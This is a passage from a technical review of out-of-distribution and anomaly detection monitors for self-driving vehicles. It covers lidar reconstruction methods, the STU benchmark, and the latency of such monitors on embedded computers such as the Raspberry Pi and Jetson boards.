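*Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) describes the closest test on real roads, which aimed to find clips worth showing to a human reviewer, such as reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. The method hides half of each image, predicts V-JEPA 2's features for the complete image, and scores the clip by the prediction error. It fills in missing parts of the current image rather than predicting future ones.

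The researchers trained the predictor on nuScenes. In the first test, the ordinary clips came from nuScenes, and most of the unusual ones came from two other data sets, Waymo and BDD100K. The method had an average precision of 0.89, where chance was 0.50. In the second test, all 83 clips came from nuScenes, and average precision fell to 0.29, where chance was 0.24. An untrained predictor did about as well, at 0.30.

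The first result reflected which data set each clip came from. The prediction error separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965, probably because the cameras and colours differed. Earlier tests that took ordinary and novel images from different sources may have the same problem.

V-JEPA 2's features did contain useful information. A simple classifier trained on the same features with labelled clips reached 0.50 in the second test. However, that test included only 20 unusual clips, and a clip can be "worth reviewing" without being unlike the training data, since a familiar manoeuvre can be reckless.

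Other researchers have measured surprise in the recorded paths of road users instead of in video. The model in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) receives the positions, speeds and headings of a car and its 20 nearest neighbours and predicts a code for how the scene continues. In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026), crowded junctions with turning cars and crossing pedestrians scored highest, although such scenes are routine in city driving, if difficult.

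No one appears to have published a test of a large generative driving model, such as those in the GAIA series, as a novelty detector on real road video. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes how such models are used in driving to produce training data and run simulations. They have learned from far more varied driving than the small networks in CARLA, so they might predict better, but they might also predict rare hazards too well to flag them. A test of this would need both ordinary and unusual clips from every source, as Pavuluri and colleagues recommend, so that a model could not score well by recognising the camera.

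## Lidar point clouds and range images

Lidar supplies its own light, so dusk and street lamps, which can disrupt a camera monitor, hardly change the distances it measures. But its output is harder to reconstruct than an image. A camera frame has a fixed grid of pixels, while a lidar sweep is a list of points, one for each laser pulse that came back, and its length changes from sweep to sweep. The order of the list carries no meaning, so a monitor cannot simply compare the hundredth point of the original with the hundredth point of the reconstruction.

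The points also thin out with distance because the beams spread. A sensor with 64 beams over a vertical range of 28° and 2,048 measurements per turn gets about 107 points from a box half a metre wide and high at 10 m, but only about seven at 40 m. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list this uneven density and gaps in the scans among the reasons why ordinary and novel data are harder to separate in 3D than in images.

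### From a sweep to a range image

A range image gives every point a fixed place, set by the direction of its beam. With the sensor at the origin, x pointing forward, y to the left and z up, a point has

distance r = √(x² + y² + z²)

azimuth θ = atan2(y, x)

elevation φ = arcsin(z / r)

In an image with W columns and H rows, the point falls in

column = W × (180° − θ) / 360°

row = H × (φ_max − φ) / (φ_max − φ_min)

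with both numbers rounded down. Here φ_max and φ_min are the highest and lowest elevations that the sensor covers.

Suppose the sensor covers elevations from 3° down to −25° and the image has 2,048 columns and 64 rows. A point 10 m ahead, 5 m to the left and 1.5 m below the sensor has a distance of 11.28 m, an azimuth of 26.6° and an elevation of −7.6°. The cell at column 872 and row 24 therefore stores 11.28. An autoencoder can now process the sweep like a camera frame. The conversion loses a little information because a cell that receives two points usually keeps only the nearer one.

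### Comparing two sets of points

A network can also output a list of points directly. The usual measure is then the Chamfer distance, which Triess, Peter and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations*, describe as the squared distance from each point in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Averaged in both directions, it is

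CD(A, B) = (1/|A|) × Σ min ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) × Σ min ‖b − a‖²

The first sum runs over the points a of the original, and the second runs over the points b of the rebuilt version. Each minimum is over the points of the other set.

Suppose the original has points at (10, 0), (10, 1) and (20, 0), in metres, and the rebuilt version has only (10, 0) and (10, 1.2). The squared distances from each original point to the nearest rebuilt point are 0, 0.04 and 100, which average 33.35. From each rebuilt point to the nearest original point, they are 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The missing third point affects only the first average, which is why the measure needs both directions.

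The Chamfer distance does not need matching positions, but it depends on the spacing of the points. Two sweeps hit the same wall in slightly different places, and the gaps between hits grow with distance from the sensor. A perfectly reconstructed surface can therefore have a larger error when it is far from the sensor than when it is close.

### Large errors in ordinary sweeps

Pulses sent into the sky don't come back, and glass or a wet road may reflect a pulse away from the sensor. If the program stores a missing return as 0 and the decoder fills in a plausible 20 m, the squared error in that cell is 400 m². An ordinary error of 20 cm contributes 0.04 m², so one missing return adds as much to the total as 10,000 cells with ordinary errors.

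*The Pitfall of More Powerful Autoencoders in Lidar-Based Navigation* (2021) reports that setting invalid readings to zero made reconstruction worse, so the program filled them with the average of the neighbouring beams. Another option is to leave empty cells out of the calculation, as *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) does for a different score. Both methods hide missing returns, and a sudden loss of returns may be the clearest sign that something is wrong.

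A slightly misplaced edge adds error in a camera image, but it can add far more in a range image. For example, a pole might stand 10 m away in front of a wall at 30 m. One column of the range image is 0.18° wide, or about 3 cm at the distance of the pole. If the decoder misplaces the pole's edge by one column, the affected cells are wrong by 20 m, although the edge has moved by only 3 cm. Vegetation consists almost entirely of such edges. Some beams hit leaves and others pass between them, and a slight movement of the car or the branches changes which ones do. An autoencoder cannot predict this pattern from a short code, so even an ordinary hedge can have a large reconstruction error.

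### Single objects and odd regions

Early lidar studies avoided most of these difficulties by working with less than a whole sweep. A 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues lists only one reconstruction method for lidar, a 2021 VAE by Masuda and colleagues. Its decoder outputs a set of points, and its novelty score uses the Chamfer distance. Masuda and colleagues tested it on ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of single objects, by treating known classes as anomalies, and it achieved an average AUROC of 0.763. In traffic, another program would first have to cut each object out of the sweep, and real lidar records only the side facing the sensor.

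An older field-robot study, *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (2020), reconstructed lidar sweeps with a VAE, with an average error of 39 cm per point. A classifier trained on labelled failures used the VAE's latent code, not the reconstruction error, to determine whether the robot had hit a crop row or met an obstacle.

Triess and colleagues instead trained a network to rate how realistic small regions of a sweep look, by classifying each region as real, simulated or distorted. The real examples came from KITTI and nuScenes. They trained a second network alongside it to tell these two data sets apart, and the first learned to remove the features that distinguished them. This addresses the problem that Pavuluri and colleagues met with video, where a score mainly reflected which data set a clip came from.

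The regions that scored lowest for realism included a stretch of road with extreme changes in height and the branches of a huge tree entering the field of view from above. Triess and colleagues picked out these examples without reporting detection or false alarm rates, and neither example is necessarily a hazard. The score is also uninformative where the sensor received no returns. In a separate test on artificially sharpened sweeps, the learned score ranked the results by how realistic experts found them, but the Chamfer distance and two other reconstruction errors did not.

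### A data set of unexpected objects

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025). The paper's data set, STU, made it possible to test lidar methods on such objects. The team placed chairs, buckets, a computer monitor, a surfboard and other objects on quiet roads and drove past at up to 50 km/h with a 128-beam lidar. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences with anomalies this way, and the other two show objects they came across on public roads. Nineteen of the 70 sequences are for validation. The other 51 are for testing, and the team keeps their labels secret.

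A typical sweep has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly, so averaging over the sweep would hide the object, just as averaging over a camera frame would hide lost cargo. The benchmark therefore scores individual points within 50 m of the car and includes only objects with at least five points. In the first results, an ensemble of three segmentation networks reached an average precision (AP) of only 5.2% on the test set, and the networks often classified large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence.

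A second measure, panoptic quality (PQ), counts whole objects. A detection matches a real object if the two overlap by more than 50%, measured as intersection over union. With TP matched objects, FP false ones and FN missed ones,

PQ = average overlap of the matches × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

### Rebuilding features instead of distances

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* as the first systematic study of using reconstruction to detect anomalous objects in lidar sweeps. A network pretrained for segmentation divides the space around the car into small cubes and describes each occupied cube by a list of features. The reconstruction branch rebuilds these features rather than distances.

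It does so using six prototypes, which are feature patterns learned from ordinary scenes. A decoder can use only these prototypes and a compressed version of the input, which should make unfamiliar features hard to reproduce. Like JSR-Net, the branch also trains on artificial anomalies and is penalized for rebuilding them too well. The penalty is max(0, 0.2 − e), where e is the error on the anomaly.

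Even so, the plain error at each point reached an AP of only 68.9% on the STU validation set. Ordinary variation can produce a large error, and an unusual combination of features can produce only a small one. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep the whole list of differences and compare it with the differences found on ordinary data. Their covariance score applies the squared Mahalanobis distance to these differences, whereas Denouden and colleagues applied it to an autoencoder's code.

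Suppose there are only two features, whose errors on ordinary data are uncorrelated, with means of zero and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05. A point with an error of 0.3 in the first feature alone has a squared error of 0.09 and a score of 1. A point with an error of 0.2 in the second feature alone has a squared error of 0.04 but a score of 16. Squared error would rank the first point as more novel, although an error of 0.3 is routine for that feature.

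The table shows how the results improved as Jiang and colleagues added each step.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error at each point | 68.9% | 9.84% |
| Covariance of the errors | 76.1% | 1.94% |
| Plus up to four earlier sweeps | 83.6% | 0.85% |
| Plus neighbouring points | 84.0% | 0.70% |
| Plus comparison with the surroundings | 84.5% | 0.70% |
| Plus surface corrections | 85.1% | 0.69% |

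The earlier sweeps help because a distant object may return only a few points, in different places each time. The method uses the car's recorded position to line up the sweeps and averages the scores of points that match. Points without a match keep their current score. Another small network makes the comparison with the surroundings. It predicts what kind of feature should lie at the centre of a neighbourhood and raises the score if the actual feature is unlikely.

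In a side experiment, training the decoder to rebuild features at two resolutions instead of one lowered the AP of the plain error from 60.4% to 55.0% but raised the AP of the covariance score from 63.8% to 72.9%. Choosing between the decoders by plain error alone would therefore have favored the one-resolution version, even though the two-resolution version gave the best result.

### Adding a semantic branch

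The second branch learns from labelled ordinary sweeps and from the artificial anomalies. It predicts a class for each point, such as road or vegetation, together with an anomaly score that depends on the class. A small bump is normal in a bush but suspicious on a road. If the branch has learned a correction of +2 for road and −2 for vegetation, it adds

log Σ Pₖ exp(δₖ)

to the point's score, where Pₖ is the probability of class k and δₖ its correction. A point that is 90% likely to be road gets an extra 1.90. With the two probabilities swapped, it gets −0.15.

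The two branches miss different objects. Jiang and colleagues trained them separately and set both thresholds so that 0.1% of background points raised a false alarm. The semantic branch completely missed 678 objects, and the reconstruction branch found at least one point on 249 of them. In the other direction, the semantic branch recovered only 68 of the 497 objects that reconstruction had missed. That leaves 429 objects that neither branch detected at all. (The count treats each appearance of an object in a sweep separately and includes very small ones.)

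Jiang and colleagues then trained the branches together, giving extra weight to points where the reconstruction score was misleading. The table shows the AP.

| | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction branch | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Semantic branch | 63.9% | 83.3% |
| Both combined | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The large gain for the semantic branch overstates the benefit of joint training, because the branch had reached 87.3% when trained alone before deteriorating. Joint training prevented the decline but did not match that peak, so stopping the separate training earlier might have worked as well for this branch. A final step groups the flagged points into objects and raises the scores of points in well-supported groups, which brings the combined system's AP to 90.0%.

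### Learning from raised patches of road

By April 2026, two other methods had appeared that do not use reconstruction. Li, Xiang and colleagues (*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026) train a segmentation network on artificial anomalies. Their program picks a random patch of road, raises part of it in a smooth random pattern, and labels the largest raised piece as an anomaly. They also adjust each point's score for the network's tendency to favour common classes. Jiang and colleagues adopted their technique for making anomalies and added boxes, cylinders and other solid shapes.

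The AP depended heavily on the choice of training examples. It was 2.1% with only the unlabelled objects already in the data, such as bins and parking meters, and 67.1% with only the raised patches. The full method, which treats the unlabelled objects as uncertain examples, reached 74.2%.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) introduce LIDO in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*. LIDO learns the typical features of each known class and needs no anomalies in training. They inserted computer models of objects into real sweeps, but only to create new test sets. They passed each combined sweep through a range image, so that the object hid what was behind it and had points only where the lidar's beams would have hit it. On their version of KITTI with a single object per sweep, LIDO's AP was just 10.6%.

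The next table gives the results Jiang and colleagues compiled for the STU validation set. COVAL, another method from 2026, trains on pairs of sweeps with different parts hidden from view.

| Method | Sweeps used | AP | FPR95 | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 1 | 6.9% | 37.3% | 7.3% |
| LIDO | 1 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 74.2% | 1.43% | 38.6% |
| COVAL | 1 | 89.0% | 0.13% | 58.0% |
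| Reconstruction branch alone | up to 5 | 85.1% | 0.69% | 51.7% |
| Both branches | up to 5 | 90.0% | 0.08% | 60.5% |

Reconstruction looks much stronger here than in the comparisons on camera images, but part of its lead over Li and colleagues comes from using earlier sweeps. Without those sweeps, the covariance score had an AP of 76.1%, only two points above their result. The reconstruction branch also trained on artificial anomalies and started from LIDO's segmentation network, so it is not a pure novelty detector.

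Jiang and colleagues report results only for the validation set. AP fell from 74.2% on the validation set to 61.3% on the hidden test set for Li and colleagues' method, and from 27.5% to 15.0% for LIDO, so Jiang and colleagues' 90.0% may also be lower on the test set.

The system is also not reliable enough to trigger braking. It correctly outlined 1,531 object appearances, about two-thirds of the total, but reported 331 false objects in 1,960 sweeps. This is about one false object every six sweeps, or 1.7 a second at ten sweeps a second. A false object probably persists over several sweeps, so the number of separate alarms would be lower, but still far too high.

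### Rain, fog, dust and faulty sensors

Weather and hardware faults affect the whole sweep. Raindrops and spray create scattered false points, while heavy rain or fog absorbs the laser light, leaving fewer, dimmer returns. The effect depends on the sensor. In the road recordings of *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud*, a 905-nanometre lidar picked up scattered droplets, whereas a 1,550-nanometre lidar lost many points and recorded dense clusters of noise close to the vehicle.

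The quality measure in that paper needs no training. It divides the range image into blocks and calculates how similar the distances of neighbouring points are:

I = (N / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here N is the number of points in the block, r̄ is their average distance, wᵢⱼ is a weight that is larger for points closer together, and W is the sum of the weights. Take four neighbouring beams with weights that fall with the square of their separation. If they measure 10, 10, 30 and 30 m, as two solid surfaces would, I is 0.11. If they measure 10, 30, 10 and 30 m, it is −0.72, although the average and the variance are the same. (The paper also offers equal weights as an option, but I is then −1/(N − 1) whatever the distances are.)

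A second factor magnifies the result when the returns are dimmer than usual. The sweep's score is the average over all blocks. The test used trucks that had covered more than 10,000 miles on public roads. About 16,250 sweeps scored below −0.4, and roughly 16,000 of these contained visible noise, mostly from rain, fog or dust. One faulty sensor also produced a clear drop for ten seconds as its truck passed a mobile phone mast. Vehicles close alongside, power lines and vegetation caused more than 95% of the 250 or so false alarms.

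These figures give a precision of 98% but no detection rate, because they cover only sweeps with low scores. The number of false alarms per hour is also unclear. The paper reports 230 hours of recordings at ten sweeps a second, which would be 8.3 million sweeps, but it states a total of 828,000. The monitor raised about one false alarm an hour if the 230 hours is correct, or about eleven if the stated total is correct.

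Another approach is to train a network on images of the returns' brightness. According to the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did this in a 2021 study using DeepSAD, a method related to deep SVDD that also learns from abnormal examples, in this case sweeps recorded in rain. In simulated driving, its novelty score had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rain intensity. Because the network was trained on rain, this task is easier than recognising an unknown fault.

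### An alarm for the whole sweep

There is very little evidence that reconstruction error works as an alarm for a whole lidar sweep. The STU results concern points and objects, and the ShapeNet test concerned single shapes. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test, which used a ground robot in a tunnel. The autoencoder reconstructs twelve summary numbers per sweep, not the sweep itself. These include the number of returns, their density and brightness, and the gap between the positions estimated with lidar and with radar.

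The input covers the last 100 sweeps, or 20 seconds at five sweeps a second. The robot stops using lidar for navigation and relies on radar when the error, averaged over up to 50 sweeps, exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in one smoke-free run.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two routes, each with and without artificial smoke. Neither smoke-free run caused a lasting false alarm, but the autoencoder had been trained on one of them. In the smoke run on that same route, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar stopped delivering sweeps. The lidar-based position later drifted by kilometres, so the switch was clearly needed. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report when the smoke became thick enough to matter, so the alarm's delay is unknown.

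On the other route, the lidar also stopped delivering sweeps. An autoencoder that receives no new input produces no new error, so the robot needs a separate rule that switches to radar when the latest sweep is more than 1.5 seconds old. A reconstruction monitor on a road vehicle would need a similar rule.

Four runs in two tunnels cannot establish a false alarm rate for traffic, where hedges, lorries and open fields constantly change the number of returns. The autoencoder's contribution is also uncertain. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the six numbers that describe the count and density of points, the switch came only five seconds before the lidar stalled, instead of 52. Most of the early warning therefore depended on quantities that a monitor could check directly, and the study did not compare the autoencoder with simple limits on them.

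## Running the monitor on small embedded computers

Cai and Koutsoukos timed their braking monitor on a desktop graphics card, where it kept up with the camera as long as it drew few samples. A vehicle's computer is usually smaller and also has to run the driving software, so a monitor running on it can score a frame correctly but too late.

### Thirty-five stops and five collisions

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested a novelty monitor on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. Its computer was a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a low-cost board with a four-core processor, and the monitor ran without a graphics processor. The monitor used only the encoder of a β-VAE and scored each frame by the divergence of its latent code from the prior. A monitor based on reconstruction error would have been slower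 still, because it would also have had to run the decoder.

The team trained the β-VAE on 2,350 street images from nuScenes and then on 620 images of the test track. In each run, the robot drove towards an obstacle 70 cm away, and the monitor's alarm stopped its wheels. The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, with a median gap of 14.5 cm, and hit the obstacle in the other five.

In all five collisions, the camera had captured a frame that scored above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but the monitor finished processing it only after the impact. Passing images to the monitor and stop commands to the motors took very little time. Most of the delay came from the monitor's own computation, which had a median of 0.542 seconds. (The paper prints this as 542 seconds, but its other timings rule that out.)

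The camera took 30 frames a second, so about 16 frames arrived while the monitor processed one. The program dropped all but the latest. Over the 40 runs, the monitor scored only 288 frames, between two and eleven per run.

If an obstacle comes into range just after the monitor takes a frame, the first result that reflects the obstacle arrives after two executions. The table shows the last two executions before each collision.

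| Collision | Second-to-last execution | Last execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.202 s | 1.328 s | 2.530 s |
| 2 | 0.721 s | 0.846 s | 1.567 s |
| 3 | 0.885 s | 0.830 s | 1.715 s |
| 4 | 0.664 s | 0.621 s | 1.285 s |
| 5 | 0.747 s | 1.073 s | 1.820 s |

All ten executions took longer than the median. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the delays came from the operating system, a version of Linux that does not guarantee when a program will run. A monitor's average speed is therefore a poor guide to its safety. A car at 50 km/h would travel 35 m in the 2.53 seconds of the first collision.

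The very sensitive threshold also contributed to the 87.5% success rate. The team set it at the 80th percentile of the scores on ordinary images, so it flags about a fifth of ordinary frames. At the median speed, that is one false alarm every 2.7 seconds. The monitor executed roughly seven times per run on average, and a monitor that flagged a fifth of frames at random would raise at least one alarm in seven executions about 79% of the time. Every run had an obstacle in the lane, so the test does not show how often the robot would have stopped on a clear track.

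### The cost of the decoder

Feng and colleagues timed three monitors on the same type of board: a reconstruction monitor modelled on the Vanderbilt VAE, the encoder-only β-VAE, and their own optical-flow monitor, which also uses only encoders. They then converted each network to 8-bit integers for Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator that connects to the Pi by USB.

| | Reconstruction | Encoder only | Optical flow |
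|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 12.7 ms, 47.2 MB | 7.2 ms, 14.3 MB | 7.6 ms, 8.8 MB |
| Raspberry Pi | 346.5 ms, 101.0 MB | 230.5 ms, 14.3 MB | 149.4 ms, 8.7 MB |
| Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit | 492.0 ms, 25.5 MB | 20.6 ms, 3.7 MB | 58.3 ms, 2.4 MB |
| Distance at 50 km/h during the 8-bit time | 6.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |

The Edge TPU accelerator made the encoder-only monitor 11 times faster but slowed the reconstruction monitor by 42%. It could not run most of the decoder's layers, so the Pi's processor had to compute them. According to Feng and colleagues, sending intermediate results back over USB took more time than the accelerator saved on the encoder. Another accelerator might support the whole decoder, so reconstruction would not necessarily slow down on other hardware.

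The reconstruction network on the Pi also differed from the one on the workstation. The original encoder had pooling layers, which shrink the image and record positions that the decoder needs later. The conversion software could not pass on these positions, so the team removed the pooling layers, which more than doubled memory use. This change probably doesn't explain the slow times on the Pi, because the encoder-only monitor kept its design and slowed down by a factor of 32, compared with 27 for the reconstruction network.

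Once a network runs quickly, preparing its input takes up a large part of the total running time. Resizing the image takes almost half of the encoder-only monitor's 20.6 ms. In the optical-flow monitor, calculating the flow takes 31.7 of the 58.3 ms.

To reach that speed, the optical-flow monitor had to use two consecutive frames instead of seven. On nuScenes images with artificial rain, this lowered its precision from 74% to 55% at a detection rate of 95%. The shorter input also reduced the monitor's accuracy on unfamiliar data sets, which had been its main strength.

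### What 8-bit numbers do to the score

Converting a network to 8-bit integers, or quantization, replaces each value with one of 256 steps:

integer = value / scale + zero point, rounded to a whole number

With a scale of 0.016 and a zero point of 13, close to the settings for one part of the optical-flow monitor, the value 0.5 becomes 44, which converts back to 0.496. The designer chooses the scale from typical data, here the ordinary training images, and the conversion clips any value outside the range of that data. A novel frame may produce such extreme values, so clipping could reduce its novelty score.

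Feng and colleagues write that accuracy "dropped a little" for all three monitors, but show the losses only in a chart. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) give more precise figures in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested an optical-flow monitor and a β-VAE on Duckiebot images with artificial weather or changed lighting, and averaged the AUROC over two kinds of novelty.

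For the optical-flow monitor, quantization lowered the average from 0.998 to 0.982 with 120×160-pixel images and from 0.942 to 0.904 with 48×64-pixel images. For a β-VAE with very small images, it raised the average slightly, from 0.802 to 0.817. Both monitors use only encoders, so these figures do not show how much quantization would reduce the accuracy of a monitor that uses reconstruction error.

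Rounding the reconstructed image should barely change the reconstruction error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding to 256 levels shifts each value by at most 0.002 and adds about 0.0000013 to the mean squared error. Rounding inside the network could have a larger effect, because errors carry over from each layer to the next.

### Smaller images and smaller networks

Shrinking the input also saves time. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran reduced the β-VAE's input from 224 by 224 pixels in colour to 29 by 29 in greyscale, or from 150,528 values to 841. Before quantization, this lowered the average AUROC only from 0.831 to 0.802. But an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of novelty. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the AUROC was 0.823 for changes in brightness but 0.5, the same as chance, for rain. Shrinking an image preserves its brightness but blurs raindrops into the background.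 It would probably blur small obstacles on the road too, though the study tested only changes that affect the whole scene.

Lower precision did not always save time either. On the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, most versions of the β-VAE ran slower with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, probably because converting the data took time.

In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) made the network itself smaller by training an encoder with half as many units per layer to imitate a larger one. On a Jetson Nano, this cut the average time from 132 to 54 ms and the size from 12.4 to 4.4 MB. The AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for unfamiliar backgrounds, a far larger loss than quantization caused. They ran the encoder on the main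 processor because a driving network may need the graphics processor.

### Sharing the processor

Most of these timings assume that the monitor has the computer to itself. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, ran a monitor alongside other driving software on a newer Duckiebot with a Jetson Nano and a real-time version of Linux. When each ran alone, the optical-flow monitor took 53 ms on average, the object detector 163 ms and the lane follower 40 ms.

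With all three running, the monitor's response time stayed below 800 ms, but that limit is 15 times its average when it ran alone. A car at 50 km/h would travel 11 m in 800 ms. The object detector slowed the most. Yuhas and Easwaran attribute this to a processor near full load and to a lack of memory, which forced programs to keep moving data in and out of storage. The robot still stopped for falling confetti, which stood in for snow, and drove to the end of a clear track without a false alarm.

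The load on a shared processor also depends on the scene. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), traffic sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, a more recent model, took about 31 ms for a frame with nothing to classify and about 259 ms for one with 11 detected regions. A monitor on the same processor could therefore be slowest on busy streets, where a late warning may do the most harm.

Adding a monitor can also delay the network it is supposed to protect. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, therefore designed the two together. An object detector and a monitor took turns on a Jetson Nano's graphics processor, and an alarm from either one triggered the brakes. If one of them missed its deadline, the system discarded its result. They compared designs by

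risk = 3 × P(no braking despite a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard)

where P is a probability. The first failure counts three times as much because it can cause a head-on collision, whereas unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end one.

At four frames a second, the best design with a monitor reduced the risk from 0.634 to 0.210. (The paper calls this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the absolute difference; the relative reduction is 67%.) Fitting a monitor with 64-by-64-pixel images required shrinking the object detector's input from 192 by 192 pixels to 160 by 160. At five frames a second, no combination of detector and monitor was feasible.

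The encoder-only β-VAE produced a lower risk than the reconstruction monitor in every experiment, because the reconstruction monitor missed too many deadlines. The experiments used images from CARLA, with artificial rain as the novelty. Yuhas and Easwaran caution that the risk calculation is valid only if hazards and unusual conditions are as common in the test data as on the road.

### A latency budget

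The time to score one frame is only part of the delay between a hazard and the vehicle's response. If an alarm requires k novel frames in a row, the delay is roughly

delay = wait for a frame + preprocessing and inference + (k − 1) × scoring interval + actuation

The scoring interval is the time between camera frames or the time the monitor takes per frame, whichever is longer. In the earlier example of SelfOracle's moving average, the alarm came at the seventh novel frame, so k is 7. The next table applies this to the two 8-bit monitors on the Pi, with a camera running at 30 frames a second and an assumed brake response time of 200 ms.

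| Stage | Encoder only | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before the monitor takes a new frame | 33 ms | 492 ms |
| Preprocessing and inference | 21 ms | 492 ms |
| Six more frames for smoothing | 200 ms | 2,952 ms |
| Actuation | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 454 ms | 4,136 ms |
| Distance at 50 km/h | 6.3 m | 57 m |

Without smoothing, the difference between the monitors would be about 13 m of travel. Smoothing increases it to 51 m, because the slow monitor takes almost half a second for each additional frame. The slow monitor could average fewer frames, but that would allow more false alarms.

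Braking from 50 km/h takes about 12 m more on a dry road, so the encoder-only monitor would have to start detecting an obstacle from 18 m away and the reconstruction monitor from about 70 m. An obstacle 30 pixels wide at 40 m is 17 pixels wide at 70 m, so it is even easier to miss when the error is averaged over the frame.

The budget doesn't account for other programs competing for the processor. If the encoder-only monitor ran 15 times slower on every frame, as the second Duckiebot's monitor may have done at its slowest, the total would be 2.7 seconds, or 37 m of travel.

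It also assumes that the program drops frames it has no time for. If it queues them instead, the delay keeps growing. At 58.3 ms per frame, the optical-flow monitor can score about 171 of the 300 frames that arrive in ten seconds. The remaining 129 would leave it 7.5 seconds behind. Dropping frames, as the first Duckiebot did, is safer, although the monitor may miss a hazard that is visible only briefly.

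### Newer vehicle computers

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested an anomaly detector called PixOOD on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in current test vehicles and far more powerful than a Raspberry Pi. PixOOD compares features of small image patches with stored examples from ordinary scenes and does not reconstruct anything. The original program took 240 ms per frame, mostly because one scoring step ran on the main processor. Moving that step to the graphics processor and optimising the rest cut the time to 13.3 ms, excluding image loading.

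The fast version used images 640 pixels wide. PixOOD's best road result, an average precision of 87.5% on Lost and Found, used images 2,048 pixels wide and was measured only on the road area. Over the whole frame, average precision was below 1% because of false detections beside the road. On railway scenes, the version that ran in 13.3 ms had an average precision of 39.5%. The timing shows that a good implementation can make a detector fast enough for a vehicle, but not that the detector stays accurate at that speed.

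Image resynthesis needs more computation because it runs several networks in sequence. SynBoost took 1.5 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, even though its generator works at half the original resolution and its comparison network at a quarter. Di Biase and colleagues timed their lighter version on a desktop card and did not report a test on a vehicle's computer, though they consider it ready for use in autonomous machines.

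The amount of computation a diffusion monitor needs depends on how it calculates the score. Moradi (2025) argues in *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* that reconstruction with many denoising steps is impractical in real time. A monitor can instead add noise, run the model once, and measure how accurately the model predicts that noise. It can also do this for several noise levels in parallel.

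*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) compares the two approaches on image features. On Road Anomaly, reconstruction reached an average precision of 84.6% at its best noise level, while two scores that need only one pass each reached 86.7%, so the extra computation for reconstruction brought no benefit there. These tests also used a desktop graphics card.

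World models are slow even on the Orin. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) gives average times of 1.7 and 5.1 seconds for two models that drive a car, which a faster sampling method reduced to 0.87 and 3.7 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 12 m in 0.87 seconds and 51 m in 3.7 seconds. These models plan the car's path, so their times are only a rough guide to how long a monitor would take. A car that already drives with such a model could reuse its predictions for novelty detection, which would take much less computation than running a second model.

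De Martino and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic measurements of speed and energy use for anomaly segmentation on embedded vehicle hardware. No one appears to have published timings for an ordinary reconstruction autoencoder, a resynthesis monitor or a diffusion monitor on an Orin-class computer while it also runs a full perception system. An ordinary autoencoder is small enough that its average run time would probably be acceptable. However, the Duckiebot collisions followed unusually slow executions, so developers need to measure the longest delays between camera input and braking under full load.
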